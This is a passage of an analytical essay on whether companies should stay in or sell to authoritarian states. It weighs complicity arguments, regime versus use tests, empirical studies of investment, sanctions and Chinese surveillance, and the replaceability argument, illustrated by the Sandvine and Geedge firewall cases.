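2. Anyone who contributes to Putin's ability to wage war is complicit in an unjust war.
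3. Companies that pay taxes in Russia contribute to that ability.
4. So companies act immorally by continuing to pay taxes there.

A related argument is that companies that carry on as usual help ordinary Russians feel that their government has done nothing unacceptable. Ó Laoghaire concentrates on taxes because their contribution is easier to measure.

Part of the appeal of the clean hands argument is that it does not depend on predicting how Russians will react. It should also worry people who want business to stay out of politics, because it asks companies only to avoid taking part in a wrong, not to conduct a foreign policy.

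The difficulty is in the second step. If every contribution counts as complicity, so does paying taxes to any government that enforces an unjust law. People who heat their homes would be complicit too, because their demand slightly raises the price of Russian oil and gas. Some philosophers accept this, but few conclude that everyone must stop paying taxes. Complicity this broad is too common to establish a duty to leave.

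If only significant contributions count, most companies are not to blame. The test is whether the wrong would still have happened, on much the same scale, without the company's contribution. Ó Laoghaire thinks the very largest companies might contribute significantly. His example, the French supermarket chain Auchan, had about 30,000 staff in Russia and revenues of around $6 billion in 2019. He expects a company of that size to pay hundreds of millions of dollars in tax. But he puts the direct cost of the war at around $900 million a day, so a year of Auchan's taxes would have paid for at most about a day of fighting.

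A supporter of the clean hands argument could object that this test covers only one company at a time, when a thousand companies together pay for much more. That objection is fair, and it might give each company a reason to join a collective exit, but it is a weaker reason for a company to leave on its own.

Ó Laoghaire argues that even a complicit company may not have to leave, because complicity is serious but the alternative is sometimes worse. He imagines a poor democracy with a corrupt but popular leader who will not feed his people during a famine. Foreign governments that send food will help him win the next election and go on stealing, but it would be grotesque to let people starve for that reason.

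### Spattered hands

Ó Laoghaire prefers to say that companies in Russia have "spattered hands", a term he takes from the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein. She used it for aid agencies in war zones that cannot feed the hungry without some of the food or money ending up with militias. These agencies mostly mean well and do some good, but they knowingly contribute to injustices that other people commit. He thinks companies whose taxes help to fund a war are in a similar position. The comparison is generous to companies, since an aid agency exists to help people and most companies go abroad to make money.

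Companies with spattered hands have to weigh the good they do against the harm. Ó Laoghaire suggests that they consider four questions:

1. Do they have procedures for understanding the conflict and the likely effects of their decisions?
2. Can their presence make people less willing to continue the war?
3. Would leaving, or threatening to leave, help to bring about a just outcome?
4. Do they meet important rights that people would lose if they left?

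Ó Laoghaire concludes that drug companies should usually stay, because leaving would almost certainly harm patients and probably do nothing to end the war. Large companies on which the government depends have a strong reason to leave or threaten to. Companies that stay owe something to the victims. Pfizer and Merck promised to give their Russian profits to humanitarian relief in Ukraine, and he regards such donations as compensation the companies owe, not as charity.

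He assigns no weights to the four questions and admits that they provide no formula. But they show why a pharmacy chain and a weapons supplier should not get the same grade for staying, a difference that Sonnenfeld's list tended to obscure.

This defence of staying depends on the harm being indirect, as it is when a supermarket pays taxes. When a company sells face-matching software to the police, the product itself identifies protesters. The company could be complicit even under the narrow test that most taxpayers don't meet, since the police might not have arrested a protester without its software.

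The four questions also favour refusal here. A police supplier may have excellent procedures, but its presence makes repression easier, and it can reduce that harm by withholding updates and repairs. Few people would lose an important right if it left. Families of missing children are an exception, and the company should take their interests seriously, but it could offer to help a children's charity or a hospital find the children without connecting its software to the city's cameras. Some police suppliers, such as a company that maintains the emergency telephone system, have a better case for staying because their position is much like a drug company's.

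Ó Laoghaire was writing about war, and a police state at peace may differ in important ways. It may have no fighting to end, so a company that stays until the danger has passed could stay for decades.

### Selling only to democracies

All these arguments require judgement about a particular regime or product, and a company may prefer a simpler rule, such as a regime test under which it would sell only to democracies. Some AI companies already exclude customers by country.

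In *It's time for business to end its Faustian pact with autocrats* (2022), David Kamenetzky, a former executive at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev, and Leopoldo López, a Venezuelan opposition leader who had spent years in detention, argue that foreign companies give autocrats legitimacy, tax revenue and technology. They want to add an F for freedom to ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards that many investors use. Companies would have to explain what they were doing to promote democracy, and those in China would need a plan for leaving.

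The Human Rights Foundation's *The Blurry Lines Between Private and Public* (2025) argues that companies often cannot avoid doing business with an authoritarian government by selling only to private customers. In Cuba, a military-controlled conglomerate runs nearly all of the tourist industry, so foreign hotel chains work with it. In China, about 73% of private companies had Communist Party organisations by 2018. The paper concludes that the line between private business and the state is often meaningless in such countries. That is true of Cuban hotels, but it goes too far as a general claim, because a small private restaurant in China is not an arm of the state.

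The main advantage of a regime test is that a company can apply it before meeting the customer. A sales manager who stands to earn a commission has an incentive to believe that the interior ministry only wants to find missing children, but a regime test doesn't depend on his judgment. Nor does the company have to read the ministry's search logs or rely on its promises. The test also treats rivals and allies alike. Kamenetzky and López complain that Western governments responded to the loss of Russian oil by turning to Saudi Arabia, Iran and Venezuela, and a company that applied the test consistently could not have done the same.

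But the clarity depends on where the company sets the threshold. Wenar's cut-off excludes only the worst governments. V-Dem's line between democracies and autocracies excludes many more, and it is blurred. A company would have to choose both an index and a threshold, and a manager who wanted a contract could argue for whichever index allowed it.

Elections and coups can also change the answer after delivery. A company might install cameras for an elected government that loses power two years later to a party that jails its opponents. The company can refuse to sell more cameras, but the police still have the old ones. It could reserve the right to stop updates if the country's rating falls, but a yearly rating may not fall until after the arrests. Conversely, a country passes the test as soon as it holds its first free election, even though the same officers may still be running the databases.

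Democracies also misuse surveillance. *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026), an October report by the campaign group Privacy International, takes its examples of facial recognition from Britain, Brazil, and Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories. Its chapter on spyware covers Poland, Greece and the American immigration agency ICE as well as Egypt, Sudan and the Gulf monarchies. Its accompanying summary, *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026), applies the word "authoritarian" to ways of using technology, whatever the form of government. A use counts if it systematically undermines democratic principles, erodes the rule of law, exerts significant social and political control, or makes the surveillance of communities seem normal.

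The report is a collection of cases chosen to show abuse, so it does not establish that democracies abuse surveillance as often or as badly as dictatorships. A defender of the regime test could also argue that victims in democracies have more ways to fight back. The report covers a European Parliament inquiry into spyware and lawsuits that Gulf dissidents have brought in Britain. But Privacy International finds that victims often have no redress, and an inquiry held after police have searched a journalist's phone does not undo the search. A company that sells to every democracy without asking questions will be involved in some of these cases.

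### The two tests compared

A use test, such as the one Microsoft applied to the Israeli military, gives different answers from a regime test in several situations:

| Situation | Regime test | Use test |
|---|---|---|
| The interior ministry of an authoritarian state wants face-matching software to find missing children | Refuse | Sell only if the company can keep the software away from protests, and can check |
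| The health ministry of the same state wants software for hospital appointments | Refuse | Sell |
| Police in a democracy want to scan the faces of peaceful demonstrators | Sell | Refuse |
| A democracy that already has the software becomes authoritarian | Refuse new sales | End support if the police misuse it |

The use test gives better answers about the hospital and the demonstrators. Under the regime test, patients lose a useful service because of a government they did not choose, and demonstrators in a democracy get no protection. A company could limit the regime test to police and military customers, which would solve the hospital problem but still leave those demonstrators unprotected.

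For the interior ministry, the use test is only as reliable as the company's information. A company that goes by the stated purpose will sell, while one that investigates the ministry's record and insists on outside audits will probably refuse. But a company that wants the contract can persuade itself that weak audits are strong enough, and the police may later find other uses for the software, as they did in Delhi. The company therefore has to keep checking for as long as the police use the software.

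Whether a company can learn how police use its technology depends largely on the kind of government. In a country with independent courts and a free press, a judge can order the police to disclose their records, and a journalist can report that officers scanned a march. Under an authoritarian government, the interior ministry can keep its records secret and jail anyone who leaks them, so the company would learn mostly what the ministry wanted it to know. This is the best argument for giving some weight to the regime when selling police technology. A company can judge every sale by how the product will be used, and still refuse to sell tools for identifying or tracking people to governments that aren't subject to independent checks.

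## Does foreign business loosen or strengthen authoritarian rule?

Companies that defend staying in an authoritarian country and campaigners who want them to leave both rely on predictions about how foreign business affects the regime. Researchers have been testing these predictions since the 1980s, and the results depend heavily on the kind of business. Foreign factories and services are associated with slightly less state violence, and foreign oil and mining with slightly more. Police surveillance systems in China have led to more political arrests and probably to less unrest. Outside economic pressure seldom changes what an authoritarian government does.

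### Investment and state violence

Most studies of investment and human rights compare many countries over many years. They usually rate repression from 1 to 5, based on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. A score of 1 means that torture and political imprisonment are rare, and a score of 5 means that state terror reaches the whole population. Researchers then look for a link between a country's score and the foreign investment it receives, after allowing for other influences such as wealth and civil war.

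The early studies contradicted each other. Bruce London and Bruce Williams argued in 1988 that foreign corporate investment was associated with worse protection of basic rights. In 1996 William Meyer found the opposite, and suggested that foreign investors help create an urban middle class and a more stable and tolerant society. In 1999 Jackie Smith, Melissa Bolyard and Anna Ippolito found no consistent effect.

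Hafner-Burton showed in *Right or Robust?* (2005) that they had partly been measuring different things. Meyer counted only American investment, for example, while Smith and her colleagues counted net investment from the whole world. Hafner-Burton tested five measures of investment on data from 177 states between 1976 and 2000. She ran the analysis many times for each measure, always allowing for democracy, income and the previous year's repression, and adding different combinations of three other factors, such as debt, literacy and civil war.

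When Hafner-Burton measured investment as total flows in and out of a country relative to the size of its economy, more investment went with less repression in every combination of controls. When she used net inflows in dollars, more investment went with significantly less repression in about 63% of the combinations and significantly more in 25%. A researcher could therefore get either answer by choosing a defensible measure and set of controls. On balance, she thought investment very likely went with better treatment of citizens, but she warned against general claims.

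She reached a similar conclusion about trade, except that countries with high export earnings seemed more likely to repress their people. That result deserves caution because the measure is in each country's own currency, which makes comparisons between countries doubtful.

An average for all investment may also hide opposite effects in different industries. *US Multinationals and Human Rights* (De Soysa, Janz and Vadlamannati, 2020) separated American investment in oil and mining from investment in manufacturing and services, across 157 countries from 1999 to 2015. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures are spread) in oil and mining investment went with a worsening of about 0.1 points on the five-point scale. An increase of one standard deviation in other investment went with an improvement of about 0.23 points. Both changes are small, since the gap between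 "limited" and "extensive" political imprisonment is a full point.

De Soysa and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a company can leave. An oil company has to go where the oil is and invests heavily in its wells, so a dictator can safely ignore its threats to leave. It may also prefer a ruler who has signed its contract to an unknown successor. A manufacturer can move more easily, so its objections should carry more weight, as those of American technology companies apparently did in India in 2002. This is plausible, but national investment figures cannot show whether any company made such a threat.

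They also argue, on weaker evidence, that democratic institutions protect people from the harm that oil and mining investment does. They did not detect the harm in countries with strong institutions, but when they tested directly whether democracy changes the effect, the result was not statistically significant.

Investors choose where to go, which is a problem for all these studies. If manufacturers avoid countries where the police shoot demonstrators, investment will be associated with less repression even if it has no effect on it. Oil companies have less choice of location, so the contrast between industries could partly reflect where each kind of company is willing to operate.

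De Soysa and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing each country with itself over time and using the previous year's investment. They also repeated the analysis with a method that uses earlier values of investment to stand in for later ones, and the results barely changed. But this method works only if earlier investment is connected with today's repression solely through later investment, which might not be true. For example, a company that expects a country to become calmer could build a factory there several years in advance.

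### Trade and democracy

Many supporters of engagement hope it will make a government both less violent and easier to vote out, but the first can happen without the second. In *Economic Integration and the Transmission of Democracy*, Tabellini and Magistretti (2025) used data from 1960 to 2015 to study whether trade makes countries more democratic. They had to address the same selection problem, because democracies may prefer to trade with countries that are already liberalising.

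One study used improvements in air transport relative to sea transport to examine the effect of trade. Cheaper flights increased trade most between countries that are close by air but far apart by sea. Geography and aircraft technology caused this growth, so it had little to do with either country's politics.

Trade with democracies raised a country's democracy score, while trade with autocracies had little effect, according to Magistretti and Tabellini's *Economic Integration and Democracy* (2022), a set of slides on this research. The result came mainly from countries that were not democracies at the start. The slides compare the size of the effect with the very large gap between Russia's and South Korea's democracy scores in 2015.

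Tabellini and Magistretti think that trade with successful democracies makes democracy look attractive. As evidence, they report in a 2022 working paper that imports drove their result more than exports did, and that the effect was stronger with partners that supplied more of a country's consumer and cultural goods. They also concluded that other explanations, including rising incomes, could not account for the result alone. These findings fit poorly with the most familiar argument for engagement, which relies on foreign jobs creating a middle class. A foreign factory making shoes for export is not obviously part of the process they describe.

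This is some of the best evidence that commerce can loosen authoritarian rule, but it has limits as a guide for a company deciding what to do. It does not cover foreign investment. Cheaper flights also brought tourists, business travellers and ideas, so the effect attributed to trade in goods may have come from them instead. And an average over 55 years allows for large exceptions, such as China, which trades on an enormous scale with democracies and remains a closed autocracy.

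### Sanctions and divestment

Because companies have rarely left a country together, the best evidence on exit comes from economic sanctions.

The economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues examined 174 cases of sanctions between 1914 and 2000. They judged that 34% were at least partly successful, as Ó Laoghaire reports. The political scientist Robert Pape put the figure closer to 5%. Hufbauer's team counted a success if sanctions were among several measures that together changed the target's policy, whereas Pape wanted evidence that the sanctions themselves had made a difference.

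Pape published his analysis in 1997, using an earlier edition of the data with 115 cases, 40 of which Hufbauer's team had called successes. He accepted only five of those 40. He thought military force had decided the outcome in 18, and he found no sign that the target had given way in eight. He did not regard six as economic sanctions, and he considered three unclear.

Ó Laoghaire thinks Pape was right that the looser method counts too many cases as successes. Pape's test may be too strict for a government that combines sanctions with diplomacy and military threats, because the government wants to know whether the whole combination works. The test suits a company better, because a company that leaves can't threaten military force and often has no part in the negotiations.

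Hufbauer's team also found that democracies give way to economic pressure more readily than autocracies. They found only one case in which economic sanctions alone had stopped a major power's military action, the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States put pressure on Britain, a democratic ally.

Even successful sanctions seldom work by making ordinary people desperate enough to rebel. Ó Laoghaire cites research by David Lektzian and Dennis Patterson, who reject that theory as naive and argue that success depends on which groups in the target country gain and which lose. A government can try to design sanctions with this in mind, which is not possible when a thousand companies leave for their own reasons.

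Sanctions can also make repression worse. In "Better or Worse?" (2009), the political scientist Dursun Peksen used data from 1981 to 2000 and found that governments under sanctions killed, tortured and imprisoned more of their opponents. Broad sanctions did more damage than limited ones, and even sanctions meant to improve human rights made repression worse. Cause and effect are hard to separate because governments usually impose sanctions on countries where conditions are already deteriorating, but his results still give good reason to doubt that hardship makes a regime gentler.

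Campaigners cite South Africa more often than any other case. In a 1999 article in the *Journal of Business*, Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan studied the boycott by looking at how share prices moved when companies announced that they were leaving or came under pressure from legislators and shareholders. They found little visible effect on the companies, on banks with South African business or on South Africa's financial markets, partly because foreign companies' involvement in the country was small.

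Another likely reason is that factories often stayed open after their owners left. General Motors sold its South African business to local managers, who renamed it Delta and kept making cars. A sale like that changes who receives the profits but may leave the government with about the same tax revenue.

Share prices are an incomplete measure of political pressure, though. They reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and would not show whether white voters felt that the world had turned against apartheid. The most damaging financial blow probably came in 1985, when Chase Manhattan and other foreign banks stopped renewing loans. The banks acted largely because unrest had made them fear for their money, and only partly on moral grounds. Their decision suggests that withdrawing credit can hurt a government more than a foreign company's sale of a car plant to the plant's managers.

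### The exit from Russia

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, BP announced that it would give up its stake in the Russian oil company Rosneft. Shell announced its exit the next day. Sonnenfeld's list at Yale eventually included over 1,000 companies that had promised to leave or cut back.

Far fewer companies had sold their businesses. The economists Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani examined about 1,400 EU and G7 companies that had owned subsidiaries in Russia. By late November 2022, only about 8.5% had sold at least one. Sonnenfeld's team disputed the findings.

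The two counts differ partly because they measure different things. The Yale list mostly records what companies announced, including suspended sales and halts to new investment. Evenett and Pisani counted completed sales of subsidiaries. A company that had closed its shops but could not find a buyer would appear on the first list and not the second. The Yale figure is the better guide to how many companies reduced their business, and Evenett and Pisani's is the better guide to how many had given up ownership.

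Nobody has convincingly isolated the effect of these exits on the war. They coincided with severe sanctions, including a freeze on $403 billion of the Russian central bank's foreign assets. Ó Laoghaire, writing in 2023, thought it was not obvious that the exits had hampered the war effort, and the fighting went on for years afterwards.

Some of the departing companies' property ended up with people close to the government. In July 2023 the Russian state took control of the local businesses of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg, which had both been trying to sell them. It put a nephew of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya and an ally of Putin, in charge of Danone's business. These are only two cases, but they show that an exit can give a regime assets to hand out to its supporters.

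### Digital surveillance and arrests in China

Studies of surveillance technology ask a more direct question, which is what the police do differently once they have the system.

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that people who hate a dictator's government hide it, so the police do not know whom to arrest. A government that cannot find its most determined opponents may instead spend money on welfare and public services to keep moderate critics from joining protests. Surveillance makes the determined opponents easier to find. If this reasoning is right, better surveillance should lead to more targeted arrests and less spending on welfare and public services.

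Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties and districts, using the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached different places at different times. The first phase combined population databases with internet monitoring and identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted person booked a train to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. In two lawsuits, Chinese political prisoners accused the American company Cisco of supplying networking equipment for the project.

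About 40 prefectures, the administrative level above the county, had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups. Public security spending rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in counties with the completed system, depending on the statistical method, while welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly there. Local security budgets mostly excluded the cost of the system itself, so that cost does not explain all of the increase.

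The second phase added street cameras. The authorities tried them out in about 660 counties and districts, in three waves that ended in 2012. Xu combined this schedule with a database of political prisoners with 4,531 usable records of detentions between 2006 and 2017. Each year, the authorities detained about 0.1 more political prisoners in places with the new cameras than in places without them. The average was only 0.13 per place, so the number nearly doubled. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression was heaviest.

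The study has weaknesses. The prisoner database depends on what human rights groups can find out, so it misses people. Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing and courts. The spending data end in 2007, which leaves only two years to observe the effect of the first phase. And the authorities might have put cameras where they expected trouble, although Xu found no link between past political arrests and where the cameras went. Even so, the results were consistent across two different systems and two measures of repression.

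By 2017 the difference in arrests between the two groups of places had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. They compared police purchases with 9,267 episodes of unrest that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020.

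When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the technology, they hired fewer new officers, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the most facial recognition where they expect unrest. A simple comparison could therefore make the technology look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder, wind and rain can affect whether unrest also breaks out in a particular city. They identified the weather that made unrest more likely and checked whether it had less effect where police already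 had facial recognition.

An increase of one standard deviation in the police's accumulated AI purchases cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in the combination of facial recognition and cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks, which suggests that the results were not simply due to richer or better-run cities buying more technology.

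The evidence that facial recognition suppresses unrest is less certain than the evidence that unrest leads police to buy it. In the simplest version of the test, the main result is barely distinguishable from chance, though the evidence is stronger when the researchers account for more local differences. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats. Censorship could also hide some unrest, although the researchers note that Chinese authorities have generally not targeted reports of local incidents. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

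The police contracts also strengthened the suppliers. Beraja and colleagues found that two years after firms won their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, they had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the extra software was for shops and other commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. The program used to sort the products by customer was right only about 72% of the time, so the division between police and commercial software is rough. But a company that sells to the police in one country may well use the money and experience to build a better product for police in another.

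Surveillance could also backfire. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* uses a theoretical model to argue that surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also give citizens a chance to coordinate, if they have access to public information. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that AI helps rulers identify opponents and repress them with fewer resources, at least in the short run. It is more sceptical that AI can predict dissent across a whole population, and describes Chinese controls as swinging between tightening and sudden loosening. These arguments are a good reason to doubt that surveillance makes a regime permanently safe, but they don't lessen the danger to people the police have already identified.

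### Shoe factories and police software

The evidence modestly supports a shoe company's case for staying in an authoritarian country. Manufacturing investment tends to be associated with slightly less state violence, and leaving would probably not change the government's policy. An oil company has a weaker case, because oil investment tends to be associated with more violence and the company's threats to leave are less believable.

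A company that sells software to the police cannot rely on the same evidence as the shoe company. National statistics may count a surveillance firm's local office as a service business, along with hotels and banks, so the average for services could be favourable even if the surveillance firm makes repression easier. The likely reasons for the favourable average also do not apply to such a firm. People who buy a foreign phone may come to admire the country it came from, but a protester is unlikely to admire a country whose software helped the police find him.

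The five-point scale measures killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, so effective surveillance could improve a country's score. Police who can find an organiser before a march may make one quiet arrest instead of firing on a crowd. Xu expects surveillance to reduce the need for violent crackdowns for this reason. Fewer deaths would be a real gain, but the country would be no freer if people were too afraid to organise a march.

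The Chinese studies are much closer to the case of the interior ministry that wants to match faces across a city's cameras. But they cover one country with a large, well-organised police force and detailed population records, and a poorer ministry might get less out of the same software. The facial-recognition firms in the study were also based in China, so it measures the effect of the product rather than of having a foreign supplier. Still, the ministry already has cameras, and in China cameras reduced unrest only when combined with facial recognition. The company would therefore be supplying the part that seems to reduce unrest, though the ministry might be able to get it elsewhere.

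## If one company refuses, will another sell?

If one company refuses to sell an interior ministry face-matching software, the ministry may buy it from another. Sellers often use this possibility to defend a sale. In 2014 riot police in Hong Kong fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, Britain's foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States. James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, quotes this remark as an example of what he calls the inconsequence argument. Another name for it is the replaceability argument, and it has three steps:

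1. A sale is wrong only if it leaves the regime's victims worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If this company refuses, another will make an equivalent sale.
3. So the sale leaves the victims no worse off, and is not wrong.

A company that says a competitor would make the sale anyway accepts, as advocates of engagement do, that it matters how its business affects the regime's victims. It denies only that its own sale makes a difference to them.

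The second step is a prediction, and the company needs good evidence for it before it signs. Christensen imagines an arms seller who has every reason to think that nobody else is offering the same weapons, sells them anyway, and later discovers that a rival would have supplied them. The seller was reckless, and it was only by luck that the sale made no difference. Christensen adds that customers usually choose a supplier for a reason, such as price or quality, so a seller should presume that its sale will make a difference unless it has evidence otherwise. It would need to know how much its rivals can deliver, when, at what price, and whether their governments will let them.

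### Glover's beans

The classic discussion is "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover. It opens with a scientist who develops weapons because someone else would do it otherwise. Glover thought this argument very hard to challenge for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he did. He accepted that an action that changes nothing is not wrong, but he thought people conclude too easily that their own actions change nothing.

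One mistake is what Glover called a size illusion. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his paper, gives the example of a donation to famine relief. The donation will not end the famine, but it may save one person's life, which is a large difference to that person.

Another mistake is to ignore harm that is too small to notice. Glover imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover held each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total, which is one lunch.

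The bandits are like companies that each supply part of a surveillance system, such as the cameras, servers or software. They are less like rivals bidding for one contract, because only the winning bidder supplies anything. For rival bidders, the useful question is how the outcome would change if one of them dropped out.

### How much harm a refusal prevents

A simple model separates the two predictions that the replaceability argument combines. Let H be the harm the sale would do, and p the probability that a rival steps in if the company refuses. Let d be the share by which the rival's product does less harm, because it is worse or arrives later. After a refusal, the expected harm is H × p(1 − d), so the refusal averts:

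H × [1 − p(1 − d)]

Suppose p is 0.8 and d is 0.25. There is an 80% chance of a replacement that does 75% of the harm, so the expected harm is 60% of H and the refusal averts the other 40%. A d of 0.25 could describe an equally good system that arrives two years late, if the original would have been used for eight years.

| If the company refuses | p | d | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identical replacement is certain | 1 | 0 | 0% |
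| A worse or later replacement is certain | 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| A worse or later replacement is likely | 0.8 | 0.25 | 40% |
| There is an even chance of a replacement that does half the harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| A more harmful replacement is certain | 1 | −0.2 | −20% |

The replaceability argument is fully right only when a replacement is certain and at least as harmful. Companies that use it usually offer evidence that rivals exist, which bears on how likely a replacement is, but say nothing about how much harm the replacement would do. The rival's product may also be more effective, in which case refusing makes things worse.

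Nobody can measure p and d precisely, and the model leaves out some effects. Christensen points out in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* that an extra bidder pushes prices down, so a regime may be able to buy more even if it chooses another supplier. On the other hand, refusing leaves the contract to a less scrupulous rival, and Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts helped the Chinese firms they studied develop new products.

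### What makes a supplier hard to replace

The number of willing rivals affects p the most. If three rivals would each independently take the contract with a probability of 0.5, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. With d at 0.25, a refusal then averts about 34% of the harm. If two of the three rivals also refuse, the chance of a replacement falls to 50% and the harm averted rises to 62.5%. A refusal in a crowded market may therefore achieve little on its own but make the next company's refusal more effective. Real companies do not decide independently. A refusal may shame some rivals into refusing too, and attract others who see an opportunity.

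Christensen similarly argues that a government still selling arms cannot credibly ask others to stop, so each sale also gives up a chance to persuade other sellers to refuse too. Export law can remove several suppliers at once, but only those within a government's reach. There is a similar dispute over how far Chinese chipmakers could replace Nvidia.

Customised products are harder to replace than standard ones. Researchers at the Stimson Center, an American think tank, wrote in Defense One (2023) that countries can change arms suppliers, but that doing so costs money and has tactical and strategic disadvantages, and that comparable equipment is not always easy to find. Face-matching software that a company has connected to a city's cameras and police databases would also be hard to replace. If the company stops providing updates, the police are left with an ageing system, and a new supplier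 has to learn how it works or start again.

Suppliers also depend on each other. British, German, Italian and Spanish companies together build the Eurofighter Typhoon, a jet that Britain sells to Saudi Arabia. Christensen's *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* reports that when Germany stopped arms sales to the Saudis, British politicians complained that the British partner could not fulfil its contracts. A company that makes one essential part may therefore be harder to replace than the company whose name is on the finished product.

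### Pakistan's firewall

The best-documented case of one supplier replacing another is in Pakistan, where the government filters internet traffic through its Web Monitoring System. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), which summarises a year-long investigation with several media and research partners, traces the system's suppliers through trade records and a leak of company files. The Canadian company Sandvine provided the technology for the first version, installed in 2018. Sandvine left in 2023, and the Chinese company Geedge Networks supplied a new version that year.

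Geedge quickly supplied a replacement for Sandvine's system. An internal document shows the new system at four sites by 8 December 2023, according to Amnesty International's presentation of the findings, *Shadows of Control* (2025). The new system was also more capable. Its operators can block virtual private networks, which people use to get around censorship, and can see which phone and SIM card someone used to visit a website. Sandvine made the change easier by leaving behind equipment that Geedge reused in its early version. Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, said that it was not aware of Geedge and that any reused hardware was off-the-shelf equipment with no special capability, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025).

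In the model, p was 1 and d was apparently negative. But Sandvine's departure may not have made Pakistan's censorship worse, because Pakistan might have bought the Chinese system anyway. Lantern's *Pakistan*, an unsigned web page analysing the leaked files, describes a company timeline in which Geedge won a project in a "South Asian country" in May 2021, two years before Sandvine left. The page infers that the country was Pakistan. If that is right, the government was already planning to replace Sandvine's technology, and the company's departure changed little.

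Sandvine might have achieved more by refusing to sell in 2018. According to Lantern, Geedge won the first foreign contract for its main product only in September of that year, so Pakistan would have had to buy from a newcomer or look elsewhere. Other companies could have bid, and the delay might have been short. Still, Sandvine probably had more power to prevent harm before it installed the system than when it left.

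Geedge also relied on Western companies. Niagara Networks, an American firm, made the hardware that taps the fibre-optic cables, some of it reused from the first version. The French company Thales made a licensing component that Geedge's software needed to run. Thales could have delayed Geedge by withholding it, though perhaps not for long, since a firm able to build a national firewall could presumably write its own licensing software.

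### Sandvine leaves dozens of countries

Sandvine left many countries, including Pakistan in 2023. The Globe and Mail reports that it left Pakistan because of growing scrutiny of its work there. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) says it left because of American sanctions, but the scrutiny explanation fits the dates better. The US Commerce Department did not put Sandvine on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms it names, until February 2024.

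The department later removed Sandvine from the list. Its Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the company had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more. Sandvine announced that it would no longer operate in non-democratic countries, or wherever the threat to digital rights was too high. The company chose this test, which depends largely on a country's form of government, as the most reliable way to prevent misuse.

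These 56 countries could have been a good test of the replaceability argument, but for most of them there is little public evidence of who replaced Sandvine, how fast, or how well. The available evidence probably makes p look higher than it is, because a replacement may show up in trade records or leaked files, as it did in Pakistan, while a ministry's failure to find a new supplier produces no contract that could leak.

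Sandvine's equipment may still be working in Egypt, which the company had promised to leave completely by the end of 2025. In February 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other rights groups welcomed Sandvine's announcement that it had finished withdrawing from more than 20 countries, but demanded a full account of what had happened in Egypt (CPJ 2026). Access Now, a digital-rights group, is concerned about abuses involving equipment that remains there. A system without updates may lose its value slowly, so a withdrawal can prevent much less harm in its first year than you might expect from the number of countries.

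The Globe and Mail found that Geedge provided its other foreign customers, the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar, with technology they had not had before, so it was not replacing a Western supplier there. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes how China's own internet controls have become a set of components for export. A Western company considering whether to refuse a sale now faces a competitor that sells a complete national firewall.

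### Iran after Nokia Siemens

In 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German joint venture, sold equipment for intercepting calls to Iran's two main mobile operators, and a monitoring centre to the state-owned one. Dara Conduit writes in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Global Technology Industry* that activists detained during the 2009 protests said interrogators had shown them transcripts of their phone calls.

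Reuters reported in March 2012 that the Chinese telecoms company ZTE had sold Iran's largest telecoms firm a system that could monitor landline, mobile and internet communications. The sale was part of a contract signed in December 2010, less than three years after the Nokia Siemens sale. A former telecoms project manager in Iran told Reuters that the ZTE system was far more capable than other equipment he had seen there. This is one man's judgment, and it is uncertain whether ZTE replaced the older equipment or added to it. ZTE also depended on Western parts, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States to illegally shipping American goods to Iran.

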